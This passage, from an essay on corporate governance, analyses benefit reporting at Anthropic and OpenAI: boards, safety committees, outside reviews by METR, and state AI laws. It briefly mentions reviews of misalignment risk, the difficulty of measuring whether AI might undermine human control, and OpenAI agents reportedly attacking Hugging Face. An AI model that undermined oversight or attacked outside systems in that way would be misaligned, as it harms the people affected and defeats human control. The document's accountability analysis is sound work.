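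The committee seems to use its powers. In May 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice and caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but without the reasons for the delays, outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped anything that a cautious commercial board would have released.

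OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, is the obvious standard for this part of a benefit statement. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and that it specified no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, the highest risk level. By then, OpenAI had placed its Astra model at that level for cyber operations. The company had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime. A benefit statement should therefore identify the version of the framework that applied to each decision, so that readers can check whether OpenAI set the standard before it had the result.

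### What Not For Private Gain found

In November 2025 the coalition said the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission but was much better than the original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. It proposed five things to watch over the following year: how directors handled their duties to two boards, whether the nonprofit gained a new independent director, whether it gained an independent chief executive, whether the safety committee had enough resources, and whether OpenAI became more open.

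In its September 2026 review, the coalition rated OpenAI on 20 terms of the restructuring agreements. It found the company compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the rule on safety decisions, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the independent majority on the PBC's board. It rated protections for teenagers and others as partial. It could not yet judge the remaining three, which included the annual report.

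These ratings are campaigners' judgments and do not establish any breach. The eight presumptions are the most useful finding for anyone preparing a report, because OpenAI could settle most of them in a one-page statement. For example, it could confirm that the meetings with the attorneys general took place and that directors who sit on both boards completed the required annual training.

OpenAI met one of the outstanding requirements on September 9, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the public benefit corporation's. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that the appointment satisfied the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum.

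The complaint about resources is harder to answer. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC does the AI research and "ensures safety". Keeping the research in the company makes sense, but part-time directors still need staff to help them check it.

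The coalition asks OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first annual report. Four concern the safety committee: the scope of its authority, how it has used that authority, its resources, and what OpenAI told it about incidents. The other four are directors' dual loyalties, how the board decides that a director is independent, the effect of a stock offering on the nonprofit's control, and a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the corporate charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project.

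Answers on all eight would make a good chapter on governance, but they would show little about whether OpenAI's work had benefited anyone. For that, the report would also need objectives and figures for the company's effects on users, workers and others.

### The OpenAI Foundation as stockholder and judge

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, will receive the benefit statement because it owns stock, and it is the stockholder best able to act on the statement. Its Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them, so it would not have to go to court to replace a board that had failed the mission. The 74% that the Foundation ceded in the restructuring was ownership, although Fortune describes it as control.

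Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation had 26% of the votes and opposed a removal, it would take about 90% of the remaining votes to pass.

The overlap between the two boards makes the Foundation a much weaker check. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom (all but Kolter and Christiano) also sit on the PBC's board. These nine would be responsible for the benefit statement as PBC directors and then judge it as Foundation directors, so they would learn little from it and would be criticising themselves if they found serious fault with it.

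Kolter can attend PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, so the Foundation might notice a misleading statement. But if the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to vote with them to remove anyone.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain, and it will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could bias the safety committee toward moving quickly.

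The attorneys general can partly make up for these weaknesses because they can enforce the duties that the Foundation's directors owe to the mission and the public. If a benefit statement admitted a serious failure, either attorney general could ask why the Foundation had kept the responsible directors in office. The nine directors who sit on both boards therefore have a reason to keep the statement vague.

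## Where the reports fall short and how they could be strengthened

Anthropic and OpenAI could fix most of the weaknesses in their benefit reporting without any change in the law. The most useful steps would be to choose their measures before knowing the results and to let an outsider check what they report. Delaware law requires neither step, and it does little about statements that are private, infrequent or missing.

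### Missing reports

Most early benefit corporations did not produce the reports they were required to. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) studied 123 companies formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of the 100 still active in July 2014, Murray found reports from only eight. Murray searched the websites of the 76 companies that had them and tried to contact the other 24 within a single week, so that companies would not hear of the study and rush to write a report. Two said they had no report and 22 never replied. Excluding those 22 raises the reporting rate only to about 10%, far below the 30% to 60% Murray had expected.

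Most of these companies were probably small and had little legal advice. A representative of one seemed to think the company owed no report until it had revenue. Larger companies such as Patagonia did report, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic and OpenAI will do.

The study would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where companies may keep their statements private. Researchers would struggle even to list the companies. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, a survey by New York University's Grunin Center, confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations nationwide but found no comprehensive public list for Delaware.

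Murray thinks weak enforcement is part of the explanation. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the government or set a specific penalty for failing to write one. Other states have tried several penalties:

- Minnesota revokes a company's benefit status if its report is more than 90 days late. Murray points out that a company tired of its mission could skip the report on purpose, and so avoid the stockholder vote it would normally need to drop that status.
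- New Hampshire dissolves the company, which is hardly a believable threat against a company worth $1 trillion.
- Florida lets courts award legal costs to stockholders who sue over a missing report. Murray considers this reasonable, and it would suit Delaware well, because a small stockholder could then afford to sue.

Regulation need not cost much. Murray cites Britain's community interest companies, which are businesses set up to benefit a community. Their regulator worked part-time with a staff of six and oversaw more than 10,000 companies on less than £300,000 a year, or under £30 per company. It achieved nearly 100% compliance with reporting rules.

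A report that admits failure has no automatic consequences either, but this is less of a problem, because punishing companies for poor results would encourage them to hide those results. It would be better to make them explain what went wrong. The text published by the New Hampshire General Court requires a benefit corporation to describe any circumstances that hindered it from creating public benefit, and Delaware could add the same requirement to section 366(b).

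### Measures that the company chooses

A company may choose flattering measures in good faith. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley work in "echo chambers" and really believe their work is good for humanity. Directors who believe this may see no need for a measure that could prove them wrong.

In November the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a broader criticism, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). It compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three ultimately put money first when it conflicts with their mission. Training and running AI is so expensive that they must keep raising funds. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Lévesque is right, a company's legal form does little to protect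 its mission, and its own account of its success deserves little trust. The costly safety decisions that Dario Amodei listed in October are some evidence against Lévesque's conclusion.

There is a good case for letting companies choose their own measures, though. Murray notes that benefit corporations work in so many industries that lawmakers would struggle to find ones that suit them all. A rule on the share of revenue given to charity, for instance, would count against a company whose product is itself the benefit. Detailed rules could also stifle innovation and weaken people's motivation to do good. An eyewear company such as Warby Parker could count the people who received glasses they could not otherwise afford, but AI companies have no obvious equivalent measure.

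Some of the most important decisions also happen only once. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors' duty to stockholders would have required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price. An annual score would not capture such a choice, so the company would have to explain it in prose.

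A third-party standard does not solve this problem, because the company also chooses the standard. One benefit corporation named "John Franco" as its standard, and Murray was not certain whether this broke the law.

Murray proposes a sensible compromise in which each company, or the body that writes its third-party standard, would choose at least a few quantifiable measures and keep them for a set period, perhaps five years. If the business changed, the company could change its measures with the approval of its stockholders and the standard's provider. New Hampshire has a weaker rule that requires a company to apply its standard consistently from one report to the next or explain why it did not.

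Five years may be too long for an AI company, whose models and risks could change completely in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI could instead publish the next period's objectives and measures in each report. They could add measures at any time, but would keep reporting on the original ones until the period ended. This is more than Murray proposes or the New Hampshire law requires, but the added burden would be small.

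Fixed measures matter most when a company is under pressure. Kreps wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything. If each company reported every year how often its models refused a fixed set of dangerous requests, readers could see whether those guardrails had weakened.

### Facts that nobody has to check

Anthropic's risk reports, which are separate from its public benefit report, show what an outside reviewer can add. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 edition in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer in a survey about its models as a negative answer.

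More seriously, METR also found that the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Checking the figures alone would not have revealed this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

Reviewers can also compare a company's public claims with its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators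 in the private version. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but it probably led many readers to imagine a lower one.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention.

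The terms of an outside review limit how much the public learns from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after the company's feedback. But a veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because outsiders who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether the company blocked unfavourable ones.

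Anthropic has since agreed to better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the assessments METR published in November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended on it.

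METR's reviewers freely gave their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business, but the redactions mean that the public has to take much of the assessment on trust.

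A benefit statement should need fewer redactions, because rivals would learn little from how many times Claude entered an outside system or how much Anthropic's new fund paid out. No single reviewer could cover everything, since METR's expertise is in AI models and an accounting firm would be better placed to check the fund.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. No reviewer can therefore certify that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, which is the first goal in Anthropic's report. A reviewer could still check facts such as incident counts and whether the company kept its promises, and say which of the other conclusions are matters of judgment.

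OpenAI also has some experience of outside review, having taken part with Anthropic, Google and Meta in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Using the same reviewer for several companies makes them easier to compare.

Companies still choose their reviewers, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It could go further and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose who checks its public benefit report. OpenAI could give that choice to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. Both suggestions are inferences from how each company is governed, and neither company has proposed them.

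### Statements that the public never sees

According to Cooley GO, young private companies tend to write a minimal statement and send it only to stockholders, while many mature companies include theirs in a public report on their social impact. Anthropic seems to have followed a similar path.

One argument against compulsory publication is that disclosure often fails. Murray summarises the work of Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors who argue that lawmakers exaggerate its benefits and underestimate its costs. Many disclosures are too complex for their readers, and people face too many of them. This objection is strong for consumer small print but weaker for benefit statements, because journalists, researchers and campaigners already study AI companies' documents closely and can explain the statements to everyone else.

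Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold details. METR's terms suggest a workable rule for benefit statements. The company could leave sensitive details out of the public version, but would have to say where it had done so and whether any conclusion depended on the missing details.

### Two years between statements

AI can change a lot in the two years between benefit statements. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, two years would bring as much progress as four years did before. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company's first benefit statement is not due until October 2027.

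The problem is smaller in practice, because Anthropic has promised annual reports and OpenAI has agreed to publish them. Anthropic also published two risk reports in 2026, about six months apart. State AI safety laws add further duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, describes both laws.

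| | Delaware benefit statement | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Stockholders | The public; state officials for incidents | The public; state officials for incidents |
| Frequency | At least every two years | Framework reviewed yearly; incidents within 15 days | Framework kept public; incidents within 72 hours |
| Content | Objectives, standards, facts and an assessment | Safety framework and critical safety incidents | Safety framework and critical safety incidents |
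| Penalty | None in section 366 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

These laws are faster and stricter, but they cover only safety. They don't require a company to show who has benefited from its AI, or how its directors weighed the mission against profit. A company could refer to the safety documents in its benefit statement and devote most of the statement to those two questions. It could also follow the laws' timing by publishing a full report each year and sending stockholders a short notice soon after any serious incident.

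Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies could ask the same auditors to check the safety figures in their benefit statements.

### Whether investors will ask anyway

A defender of the current law could argue that a listed company has to answer investors' questions whatever its benefit statement contains. Ortutay reports that Veeva Systems, a software developer, went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, the year of Anthropic's first charter. The two companies have therefore owed about the same number of benefit statements, but Veeva's investors could trade its shares the whole time and needed far less stock to sue over the balancing duty.

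Public listing has produced little legal scrutiny of the mission at Veeva or elsewhere. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, counted 19 PBCs that were or had been publicly traded, excluding shell companies formed to take others public. Yet Drakes Landing, the first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties, concerned a private company. Investors may well have raised the mission with these companies in private, but they have much less reason to ask about people who own no shares than about profit.

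### Who could make the changes

The companies could act fastest, by writing the optional terms of section 366(c) into their charters or bylaws. Dammann compared 359 charters of listed PBCs and similar ordinary companies. Some PBCs had several terms that strengthened their commitment to a social purpose, others had none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include such terms. Anthropic already promises to publish every year, so putting the promise in its bylaws would add little burden.

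Stockholders could propose these terms themselves. Delaware law generally lets them amend the bylaws by vote, while a charter amendment also needs the board's approval. At Anthropic, however, they would need the founders' support to succeed.

Delaware's legislature could make publication and outside assurance compulsory. Murray recommends that states require companies to file their reports and set clear penalties for those that don't. Where states already required filing in 2015, the listed fees ranged from $10 to $75. Murray argues that because the state gives these companies a flattering name, it may check that they deserve it.

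Dammann advises regulators to show restraint, because listed PBCs are still working out how to govern themselves and the weaker charters may reflect their lawyers' inexperience. This argument is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which can afford the best advice. Murray also suggests exempting small or young companies. Delaware could meet both concerns by applying stricter rules only to PBCs with revenue above a high threshold. This combination is an inference, and it may not be adopted soon, as the Grunin Center found that no state enacted a relevant revision to its existing social enterprise laws in 2024 or 2025.

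Attorneys general have already obtained annual public reports from OpenAI by agreement. They lack similar leverage over Anthropic because no charity controls it. *Reinvigorating Vermont PBCs* (Healey, Nachamie and colleagues, 2021), a paper by business students at the University of Vermont, proposes a more general power under which Vermont's attorney general would oversee annual benefit reports and pay for the work partly from filing fees. California and Delaware could also ask OpenAI to accept outside assurance the next time it wants their consent to a change, though neither has said it will.

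**Securities regulators** could act once a company is listed. *Rising to Their Full Potential* (2019), an article in a Harvard law journal, discusses a possible role for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in benefit corporations' social disclosures. It covers several objections, including the burden on the agency, the cost to companies and the difficulty of writing and interpreting the disclosures. It also examines whether existing securities law would work better.

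The SEC can already act against a listed company that misleads investors about something important to them. A false incident count in a public benefit report could qualify. But a company takes less legal risk with a vague claim of "significant progress" than with a precise figure that might prove wrong, so liability alone could make reports less informative. Liability would work better alongside a rule requiring companies to publish figures.
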